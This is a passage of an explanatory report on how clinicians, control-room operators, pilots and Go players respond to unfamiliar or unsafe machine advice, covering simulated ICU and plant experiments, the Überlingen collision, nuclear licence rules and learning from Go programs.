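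Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed cases of this kind to 86 intensive-care doctors. In a computer exercise, each doctor prescribed doses for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw one of three things: the range of doses other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

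| Additional information | Difference in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are relative to the doses that doctors chose with the medical data alone. They were statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for the information about other doctors. Because they count changes in either direction, they show that the advice influenced prescriptions, but they don't measure how much of the way doctors moved towards the advised dose.

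On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 on average, and doctors still in training rated theirs at 2.55. The advice still changed the doses. Neither a doctor's attitude to AI nor their length of experience was clearly related to how closely they followed it.

The experiment could not show whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knew the correct doses. The researchers chose some patients for whom the AI's advice was close to normal practice and others for whom it was not, but the averages combine the two groups, so they do not show whether doctors gave less weight to the more unusual recommendations.

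### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

A later experiment by some of the same researchers included dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients, prescribed the two drugs, saw a recommendation and could then revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

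The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than taking them from the AI Clinician or any other real system. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. The doctors believed the advice came from a system that had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet tested on new patients.

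| Measure | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, but the other 17% would have gone ahead. The study's abstract reports 92% because it also counts requests for a senior opinion as catching the error, which assumes the senior colleague would have rejected the dose. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), which may have made up for their lack of experience.

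As the last row of the table shows, stopping the machine is only part of the problem, because many doctors who recognised that a recommendation was unsafe may still have let it influence their own prescription. Doctors changed vasopressor doses eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two, which is consistent with what Schultze and colleagues found: people can move further in absolute terms when the advice is more extreme. But the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, so a colleague might have corrected the dose.

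Asking for a second opinion was a useful response to a surprising recommendation. Doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. The small fall after safe advice was not significant.

Colleagues can also argue for the wrong decision. In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the unsafe dose but agreed to let it go ahead.

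The doctors wore glasses that tracked their eyes, but the researchers obtained usable data from only 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these 19 looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. There was no clear increase for the explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule one out. Festor and colleagues also found no significant increase in attention to the chart or the monitor. The doctors seem to have recognised a strange dose without checking the patient's data to find out why the system had recommended it.

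That may be enough when a dose is extreme, but it would be less reliable when the advice is only moderately wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" probably made the doctors look better at stopping bad advice. The doctors also had about seven minutes for each patient and no competing emergencies.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped are harder to interpret. Doctors disagreed widely about doses before they saw any advice, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable differences of opinion. Others may have prevented useful changes. Festor and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on normal practice has to recommend things doctors would not have done, and doctors then have to separate the better ideas from the dangerous ones. Their experiment tested whether doctors could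 reject strange advice that was bad, but it included no strange advice known to be better than the doctors' own decisions.

### Wrong advice in monitoring tasks

Monitoring several patients as a nurse is closer to a control-room operator's job. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases with three AI tools. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, misleading predictions made participants misjudge cases they had handled easily on their own. People who can do a task unaided may therefore still fail to correct the software when it is wrong.

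*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* studied 24 people doing an air traffic control task. Each person judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close, either alone or with advice that was right 90% of the time. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone task to study how the kind of error an aid makes affects people's trust in it and dependence on it.

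These tasks are closer to operational control than estimating historical dates is, but the aids mainly help people detect a danger. They can be wrong about whether a collision is coming, but they do not propose an unusual way to prevent it. An operator judging an untried switching plan must work out what the plan would do, which is harder. Although the controllers in the TAPAS trials noticed every malfunction of the conflict-resolving software, a malfunction may be easier to recognise than a hidden flaw in a plausible plan.

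### A model of the operator's caution

How cautious an operator should be also depends on the plant and on the kinds of mistakes the software makes. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, explored this with a computer model of an industrial process, an AI warning system and an operator. No people took part, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how real operators behave.

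The state of the simulated process is a number that starts at 50 and changes partly at random. If it goes above 100, a catastrophe occurs. The AI forecasts the next two steps and recommends a shutdown if it predicts a catastrophe, but it can give false alarms or miss real threats. The operator has only an approximate reading of the process.

When an alarm sounds, the operator compares the reading with two limits. If the reading is below the lower limit, the operator rejects the advice and keeps the process running. If it is above the upper limit, the operator shuts the process down. If it is between the two, the operator takes one cautious step to gather more information and then decides. The upper limit represents the risk of disaster the operator will tolerate, and the lower limit represents how sure the operator needs to be before dismissing an alarm.

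When the AI raises no alarm, the operator's limits depend on how much they trust it. An operator with no trust keeps the same limits as before, while one with complete trust assumes that silence means safety and does nothing. At a trust level of 0.5, limits of 60 and 80 rise halfway towards 100, to 80 and 90. This is how the model represents errors of omission.

Venger and Dozortsev ran each combination of limits at least 200 times, for 1,000 steps each, and accepted only combinations with at most 0.05 accidents per run. They accepted this high rate only because they were simulating the kind of emergency that operators practise on training simulators. Of the accepted combinations, the best was the one with the highest score. The operator gained points for identifying false alarms and for stopping in time when the AI had missed a threat, and lost points for shutdowns and information-gathering.

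In one scenario, threats were rare, the operator's reading was accurate and the AI never missed a threat. Trusting the AI completely when it raised no alarm worked well. The best limits were fairly bold, at 75 and 85, because many alarms were false and the operator could judge them accurately.

In the other scenario, threats were more common, the reading was less accurate and the AI failed to give a signal 20% of the time. Complete trust led to 0.11 accidents per run, more than twice the permitted rate, even with the most cautious limits. Being careful about alarms could not help when the operator ignored danger because the AI was silent. With trust at 0.4, the same limits produced no accidents in the simulated runs.

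The cost of gathering information also changed the best strategy. When it was low, the best limits were 60 and 70, and the operator could look further when a value fell between them. When it was high, the best limits were both 65, so the operator had to decide immediately. An operator may therefore be right to skip a check that would slow production, even if the same check would be worth making when it took only a minute.

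The AI in this model only recommends a shutdown, which every operator understands, so the model leaves out the added difficulty of judging an unfamiliar plan. It also leaves out the operator's reputation, which Venger and Dozortsev discuss separately. They argue that operators look good only when they reject bad advice. Rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice makes them look bad, and even accepting good advice suggests that the software is faster or smarter than they are. If Venger and Dozortsev are right, some operators will have a reason to reject unfamiliar advice regardless of how likely it is to be correct.

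## When advice conflicts with written procedure

An operator who is convinced that an unfamiliar recommendation is good may still lack the authority to follow it, because a written procedure covers the situation. The severity of the conflict depends on whether the advice selects a procedure, fills a gap in one, or contradicts one.

### Three kinds of conflict

Software selects a procedure when it diagnoses a fault and directs the operator to the matching instructions. If the pressure in a tank is falling, for example, either the automatic control or the gas supply may have failed, and each fault has its own remedy. The instructions stay the same, but following the wrong ones, even perfectly, will not fix the fault, so the operator mainly has to check the diagnosis.

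Software can supply details that a procedure leaves open. A procedure might tell the operator to "monitor for a while" or to set a valve within a range, and the software might suggest a time or an exact setting. The operator can accept a setting inside the range and still follow the procedure.

Advice contradicts a procedure when the operator cannot follow both. If the procedure requires the operator to stop a pump and the software recommends keeping it running, the operator needs both a reason to believe the advice and permission to act on it.

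When a procedure leaves out an action, it can be hard to tell whether the action is prohibited or was overlooked. Suppose a procedure for a leaking cooler doesn't mention restarting the pump. The engineers who wrote it may never have considered a restart, or they may have ruled it out and seen no need to say so. If software recommends a restart, the recommendation could fill a gap in the procedure or contradict a safety decision, and an operator who has only the written steps may not know which.

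### What a procedure protects, and where it fails

Many procedures contain the results of calculations that an operator could not repeat during an emergency. Suppose a procedure limits how fast a steel vessel is cooled to 50 degrees an hour because engineers calculated that faster cooling could crack it. Software that uses only temperature and production data might recommend 80 degrees an hour. The plant would return to normal sooner, and every reading on the operator's screen might look better, but the screen does not show the stress in the steel.

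Procedures also coordinate people. A field operator may open a valve at step seven, expecting the control room to have stopped the pump at step five. If the control room follows a better plan that leaves the pump running, the field operator could open the valve under pressure. Investigators can also compare an operator's actions with the written procedure, which protects an operator who followed it.

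These protections depend on the procedure being complete and up to date. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites two industrial accidents in which procedures were part of the problem. Investigators of the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England found that the instructions for filling the tank lacked detail. Investigators of the 2005 explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery found that procedures were outdated and ineffective, but also that operators had not followed the standard ones correctly, so the refinery needed both better instructions and better compliance.

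Even a good procedure covers only the situations its writers foresaw. If two pieces of equipment fail together, the step for handling one failure may rely on the other piece of equipment. Unfamiliar advice could help most in such situations, but the operator also has the least written guidance for judging it.

### Paper, screen and AI guidance in a simulated plant

Amazu and colleagues compared different forms of guidance in an experiment with 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, along with some doctoral candidates, professors and other staff, rather than working control-room operators. They trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then dealt with three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

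- The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and regulate a pump to hold the tank's pressure in the meantime.
- The cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with the cause.

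The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. Two groups used paper procedures, one with a plain list of alarms and the other with alarms coloured by priority. The other two groups had coloured alarms and read their procedures on a screen, and one of them also received AI guidance. The AI looked for early signs of a fault, warned of the likely consequences and listed the steps to take. These steps were a much shorter version of the written procedure, adapted to the state of the plant.

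*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 participants. The table shows the main statistically significant differences as the researchers added each form of support.

| Support added | Tank pressure | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures; reactor under control for longer |
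| On-screen instead of paper procedures | Faster response | Fewer of both the best and the worst results | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI guidance | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms; less serious consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The analysis included nearly 100 comparisons, so about five would have reached p < 0.05 by chance. That makes the isolated effects of on-screen procedures doubtful. The AI's effect on speed in the two simpler tasks is more convincing because it appeared on several measures with very small p-values.

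AI guidance did not significantly reduce the share of participants who failed in any of the three tasks. Its benefits largely disappeared in the reactor task, where participants faced many alarms and needed help most. Colouring the alarms by priority, a simpler change, did reduce failures in that task.

Participants also rated how well the procedures supported them, and all four groups rated them lowest in the reactor task. In the nitrogen task, the group with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated them 4.57 on average. The AI group, which had the same instructions on screen, rated them 3.98, a statistically significant difference. Some of the AI group hardly used the written procedures, so the difference cannot be attributed to the format alone.

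### Workload and situation awareness

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* compares the AI group with the group that had only on-screen procedures. On average, participants with AI reported a lower workload and scored lower on situation awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant and what would happen next.

Researchers measured situation awareness partly by asking questions during the task, such as which alarm to check first and why. They asked the AI group some different questions, including what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear, so some of the difference in scores may come from the questions.

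A real loss of understanding is still plausible. The written procedures covered finding the cause, acting and checking the result. The AI's shorter list contained mostly actions, so participants who relied on it could fix the fault without going through the diagnosis. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* reports a similar but smaller difference between paper and digital procedures in an experiment with 46 participants. Participants with paper had slightly better situation awareness, and they preferred paper.

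For an operator facing contradictory advice, having worked through the diagnosis matters more than a few seconds of delay, because the operator can then more easily see that a recommendation does not fit the fault.

### Departures that nobody counted

The researchers did not measure how often participants departed from procedure. Their closest measure was "accuracy," the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure. This does not reliably show whether participants followed the procedure, because they could skip several steps and still arrive at the right setting, or follow every step and choose a value near the edge of the range. The researchers also replaced six missing values with zero, which counts as a perfect match on this measure.

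In the reactor task, more participants failed with the plain alarm list than with prioritised alarms, even though those with the plain list stayed closer to the value in the written procedure. That value was a fixed average, but the best setting changed with the state of the plant.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the departures from procedure that observers noticed. Some participants could not tell whether an action had worked, gave up on it and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. Others skipped crucial steps while using the AI. In the group without prioritised alarms, some followed the wrong procedure because they had misjudged which alarm was critical. In the reactor task, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none concentrated on it exclusively.

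Observers saw that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and that some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read the procedures. Those who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted. When that happened, they considered the AI unhelpful and stopped using it.

Yet the AI's steps came from the same procedure. A participant still checking the cause at step one could see the AI recommending an action that the procedure reached only at step three or four, and could not easily tell whether the AI had shortened the procedure or was following a different one. Operators can therefore lose trust in advice that only selects or shortens a procedure, as if the advice had contradicted the procedure, unless the display shows which written step each recommendation matches.

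Experience may also affect which source people follow. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports that participants who knew the process industry better tended to prefer the on-screen procedures, while those who knew it least preferred the AI. The detailed comparison covers only six people. One of them, who knew the industry well, relied on the procedures and failed, but still rated the AI as more trustworthy than did a participant who had followed it. The researchers suggest that this person believed the AI would have led to a better result.

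The experiment did not include a true contradiction between the AI's advice and the written procedure. The researchers treated the AI's settings as the best available and did not knowingly give anyone wrong advice. The results show how people use a faster version of a procedure, but not whether they would break a sound procedure on the AI's advice or keep to a bad one despite better advice.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

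Airline pilots have received contradictory instructions from an onboard system and an air traffic controller. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, records 71 deaths. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet and carried collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

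An account by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives covers the Boeing crew's side of the sequence, and the BFU timeline covers the final seconds on both aircraft.

| Time | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Onboard system warns of traffic | Onboard system warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 21:34:56 | Onboard system: descend | Onboard system: climb |
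| 21:34:58 | Crew has switched off the autopilot to descend | Crew continues with the controller's descent |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:19 | Crew tells the controller it is descending on the system's command | |
| 21:35:24 | | Onboard system: increase climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

An early news account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), puts the Tupolev's climb advisory before the controller's first order to descend. In the official sequence, the controller spoke first. That sequence matters because the crew would have had to reverse a descent they had already begun to follow the advisory, and the controller then repeated the order to descend.

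Either instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had acted consistently with it. This simplified table shows the possible combinations:

| | Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | Tupolev climbs, as its system advised |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing stays level** | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |
| **Boeing descends, as its system advised** | Both descend towards each other | Aircraft separate |

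The controller did not know that the Boeing's system had told its crew to descend. The crew reported this only 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev crew had seconds to choose between an instruction from a person who could see both aircraft on radar and another from a machine.

The risk was known before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier conflict between an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737. A controller busy with another problem gave a late instruction opposite to the onboard advisory. But pilots in different countries had not all learned the same response to such a contradiction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted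 them differently. The investigators also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, for failings in its training and safety management.

### Why the rule decides in advance

Under the UK CAA rule described earlier, the onboard advisory now takes precedence in such conflicts. The guidance in *ACAS* also tells controllers not to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

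A common rule matters because each crew's best action depends on what the other crew does. Suppose two crews receive opposite advisories, and each also receives a controller's order that contradicts its own advisory. They will separate if both follow their systems or both follow the controller. If one does each, they will climb or descend together. When each crew independently follows its system with probability *p*, the chance of this dangerous mixture is:

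2*p*(1 − *p*)

If half of all crews follow the system, exactly one of the two crews will follow it in 50% of such encounters. If 99% do, this happens in about 2%. A crew using its best judgment can therefore make matters worse just by being unpredictable.

This argument alone would also support a rule that everyone must follow the controller. The reason to favor the onboard system is that it has better information and works faster. According to *ACAS*, its altitude data are more accurate than radar data, and it reassesses its advice every second. The controller may be busy elsewhere and has to explain an instruction by radio. At Überlingen, only 36 seconds passed between the advisories and the collision. EASA's safety bulletin *SIB 2013-11R1* calls a timely response by the crew the most important single factor in how well the system performs.

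Regulators can settle the conflict in advance because the system gives only a few instructions, mostly about climbing and descending. Engineers can test these against many possible encounters, and pilots can practise each one. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the only procedure the system allows after an advisory is to follow it. Following the advice is now in effect the procedure, so a pilot who does so against the controller's instruction is no longer breaking the rules.

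The permission is also narrow. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that they must obey the controller until the system issues a resolution advisory. A warning of nearby traffic alone does not entitle them to manoeuvre on their own, although some have done so. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

Crews do not always follow a rule, even when it is clear. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a later encounter in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored an advisory to descend and climbed on the controller's instruction. The other aircraft, an Airbus A319, was also climbing, as its own system had advised. The two aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

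A rule of this kind does not suit most control-room software. A grid tool can propose thousands of switching plans, and nobody can practise them all or warn every neighbouring operator to expect them. Grid operators also usually have more than 36 seconds to respond, and a rule that they must always follow the software would stop them from using that time to check its advice.

### Breaking licence conditions in a nuclear emergency

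US nuclear regulation takes a different approach, in which a qualified person may authorise a departure that nobody planned. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may operate and what equipment must be available. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from a licence condition or technical specification when:

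- there is an emergency;
- the action is reasonable;
- it is needed immediately to protect public health and safety;
- no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

Under 10 CFR 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The plant must also report a departure from its technical specifications to the Commission as soon as practical and within one hour. Because the approval comes from inside the plant, the crew does not have to wait for the regulator in an emergency.

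An AI recommendation could in principle meet these conditions, because they concern the action and not who or what suggested it. But software does not hold a senior operator's licence, so it could not approve its own recommendation. The senior operator would have to judge the action reasonable, which would be difficult if the software gave no reason that the operator could check in time.

The last condition, that no permitted action gives adequate protection, would exclude much of the advice that makes AI attractive. Suppose a reactor needs cooling and the crew has a permitted pump that can do the job, but the software finds a faster method that would exceed a limit in the technical specifications. The faster method does not qualify even if the software's calculation is correct, because the permitted pump gives adequate protection. If every permitted pump has failed and the same method would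 prevent core damage, the senior operator may be able to approve it.

Software that searches widely could also make it harder to justify departing from procedure. A crew under pressure may see no permitted way to protect the public, while the software finds one in a few seconds. Once that option is apparent and the crew has reason to think it will work, they can no longer justify a departure by saying that no permitted option was apparent. The software would be most useful here if it searched the permitted actions first and showed why each one fails before recommending that the crew break a limit.

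The rule is also limited to licence conditions and technical specifications in an emergency, so it does not give operators general permission to ignore written procedures. A recommendation to save fuel, shorten an outage or protect equipment would not meet the rule's conditions just because it was better than the usual practice.

### What nuclear simulator studies have tested

Research on software for nuclear operators has mostly concerned advice that selects or speeds up a procedure. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* summarises a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The paper also summarises work by Kang and Lee (2022) on a system for the first response to an emergency. That system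 cut operator tasks by 95% in simulated scenarios, but it used fixed rules, which limits its ability to handle events its designers did not foresee.

Both results support using software to find the right instructions quickly, but neither involves software that recommends breaking them. No nuclear simulator study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have deliberately set AI guidance against the written procedure and measured which one licensed operators followed. Such a study would need some cases where the procedure was right and others where the AI was right, to separate good judgment from simple obedience. It would also need to record whether the senior operator looked for a permitted alternative before approving a departure from the procedure.

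## What people learn from machine strategies over time

Operators who see the same unfamiliar strategy every week will eventually get used to it, but they may still not know when it works, and their own decisions may be no better when the software is down. To test for this learning, researchers need records of decisions people made without the machine, before and after studying its strategies. The board game Go has an unusually long record of such decisions.

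### Seventy years of Go moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, a result few experts had expected. From 2017, players could study at home with programs stronger than any human. They still have to play professional matches without help, so any improvement in those matches is in the players' own decisions.

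Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, one of the new programs, as the judge. In each position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had actually made. The score for each decision was:

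decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the decision scored 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel one, and the game would score 50. A game whose first novel move was move 6 would score 54.

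Decision quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose steeply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling, because each year's games add to the stock of known sequences and make it harder to do something new early in a game, but then it also rose sharply.

Novel moves also improved. Before the strong programs appeared, a novel move scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it still scored lower, but only by 0.09 points. Each game has only one such move among the 60, so this relative improvement of 0.52 points raises the average for all moves by only about 0.01. If novelty explains much of the overall improvement, it must have worked indirectly, through the positions that the novel moves led to.

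Players could have achieved all this by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of opening sequences were new, so players could hardly have memorised what came next. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players responded better even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
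- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players and dated them just before the programs appeared, so that inventions copied from these games no longer counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

They conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation, but it could still contribute. A player who half remembers the program's move may choose a good alternative close to it.

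The timing makes it very likely that the programs contributed to the improvement, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made players more inventive and whether that inventiveness then improved their play. If a player learns a better opening from a program, the player's decisions improve, and they also count as novel because nobody has used the opening before. Quality and novelty then rise together, although the novelty did not cause the improvement. Superhuman Go programs also affected every professional, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. And because a program rates the decisions, players who picked up a mistaken preference that such programs share would score higher for it.

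### Who improved, and when in the game

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019 with the choices of another strong program, Leela Zero. Before February 2017, when players first had access to a program of this strength, the average move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.76 points (30.5%) smaller.

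The improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and then grew by roughly 0.12 points a quarter. Players also made about a third fewer serious errors (moves that lost at least 10 points), and the worst mistake in each game became about a fifth smaller.

Extra practice does not seem to explain this. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older program much weaker than the best professionals. *Training with AI* (2023), a study of early chess computers by Gaessler and Piezunka, did find that computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. But Choi and colleagues note that the benefit went to players weaker than the computer. Experts may therefore have little to learn from software that is not clearly better than they are.

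Some players learned more than others:

- Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Their share of wins against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%.
- The weakest players improved by up to 49.3% and the top tenth by up to 44.8%, so even the best had something to learn.
- Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower.

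The advantage of younger players was largest in the opening, at 0.20 points over the first 30 moves compared with 0.05 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, since the board is nearly empty and a player can't work out where each option leads. It may also matter that openings recur, so a player can study them at home, whereas a position from the middle of a game will probably never come up again. If uncertainty matters more, control room operators would probably learn most from software about confusing emergencies, but if repetition matters more, they would probably learn most about situations they see every week.

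Nobody recorded which players used the programs or how much. Choi and colleagues treated the older players as a comparison group, but many of them probably used the programs too, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

### A tip that looked wrong

Go players chose to study the programs and had years to do it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which people had a few rounds of a computer game to learn a strategy that seemed wrong at first.

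Participants recruited online managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. They divided the chopping, cooking and plating among a chef, a sous-chef and a server. After two rounds the chef left, and participants played four more rounds with the other two workers. The sous-chef takes 8 steps to cook a burger and the server takes 12, so most people wanted to keep the server from cooking. But the fastest possible result, 34 steps, requires the server to cook two of the four burgers.

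The researchers first had 172 people play the understaffed kitchen without tips. For each decision, an algorithm estimated how much time the alternatives would have saved by the end of the game. It then picked the single rule that would save the most time if people followed it, which was "server should cook twice". The same players also voted for the tip they thought would help others most, and chose "server should cook once". This was closer to the best strategy but still wrong. A third tip came from a simpler program that looked for the action on which people most often differed from the best strategy.

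A further 1,011 people then completed the game with one of these tips or with none.

| Tip | Steps in first understaffed round | Steps in last round | Optimal play in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | Under 1% |
| Algorithm: "server should cook twice" | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Earlier players: "server should cook once" | 38.26 | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Simpler program: "sous-chef should plate twice" | 38.74 | 38.37 | Under 1% |

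People without a tip needed three rounds to reach the level that people with the algorithm's tip had reached in their first. By the last round, the average difference was still less than one step, or about 2%. The groups differed much more in the share of people who found the best strategy.

At first, participants followed the earlier players' tip, which was wrong, more often than the algorithm's. Compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. One participant explained, "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip". Others tried it, did worse and gave up on it. In a small pilot with 90 people, labelling the tip as coming from AI made no detectable difference.

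The simpler program's tip was also part of the best strategy, yet people who received it finished more slowly than those who had no tip, because they could not fit it into the rest of their plan. People with the algorithm's tip worked out what followed from having the server cook, and began to let the sous-chef plate twice without being told to. A correct recommendation can therefore make matters worse if the operator doesn't know what else has to change.

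This also limits the benefit of pushing people to comply. In a follow-up with 1,496 participants, the researchers paid some of them to follow the algorithm's tip in the first two understaffed rounds. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, the paid group's compliance was still 18% higher than that of people who had only the tip, but the paid group finished just 0.4 steps sooner. When the researchers combined payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip, compliance rose by 13% and performance hardly changed.

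Another group received a curriculum that led up to the tip gradually, but its compliance did not meaningfully improve. This is a slight reason to doubt Westin and colleagues' idea of starting with familiar advice and introducing different methods later, though four rounds of a game are a very short trial.

The tip stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment can't show how people would have played once it was gone. The results also exclude nearly half of the people who started this version, some because they could not finish a round in 45 steps or failed an attention check.

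### Required practice with an aid

If people need to try a strategy before they see its value, one solution is to make them try it. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) did this with a ship-monitoring task in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. People in such tasks usually decide too early and use automation at the wrong times, so the researchers at first required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Later, participants could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

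After the required practice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less than they had during it, but they performed better than they had in trials without the aid. They seem to have kept part of the better habit they had practiced. However, the aid was still available in these later trials, so some of the improvement may have come directly from using it, and the comparison does not show that participants had become better at judging ships on their own.

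Control rooms could require operators to practice an unfamiliar plan several times in a simulator before they decide whether to use it on their shift. The kitchen experiment suggests that operators would also need time to work out what else the plan changes.

### Why control rooms are harder to learn in

Operators seldom get feedback as quick or complete as Go players and the kitchen players do. A Go program can show a player almost at once how each possible move would affect the chance of winning. Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked player, said this had made the old habit of replaying games and discussing the errors "almost meaningless". The kitchen players saw their result at the end of every round and then faced the same problem again.

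One reason is that the events that test a plan are rare. Suppose a switching plan has a hidden weakness that matters only when one particular line fails, which happens on one day in 500. The chance that an operator can use the plan on 20 days without seeing the weakness is:

(499/500)²⁰ ≈ 0.96

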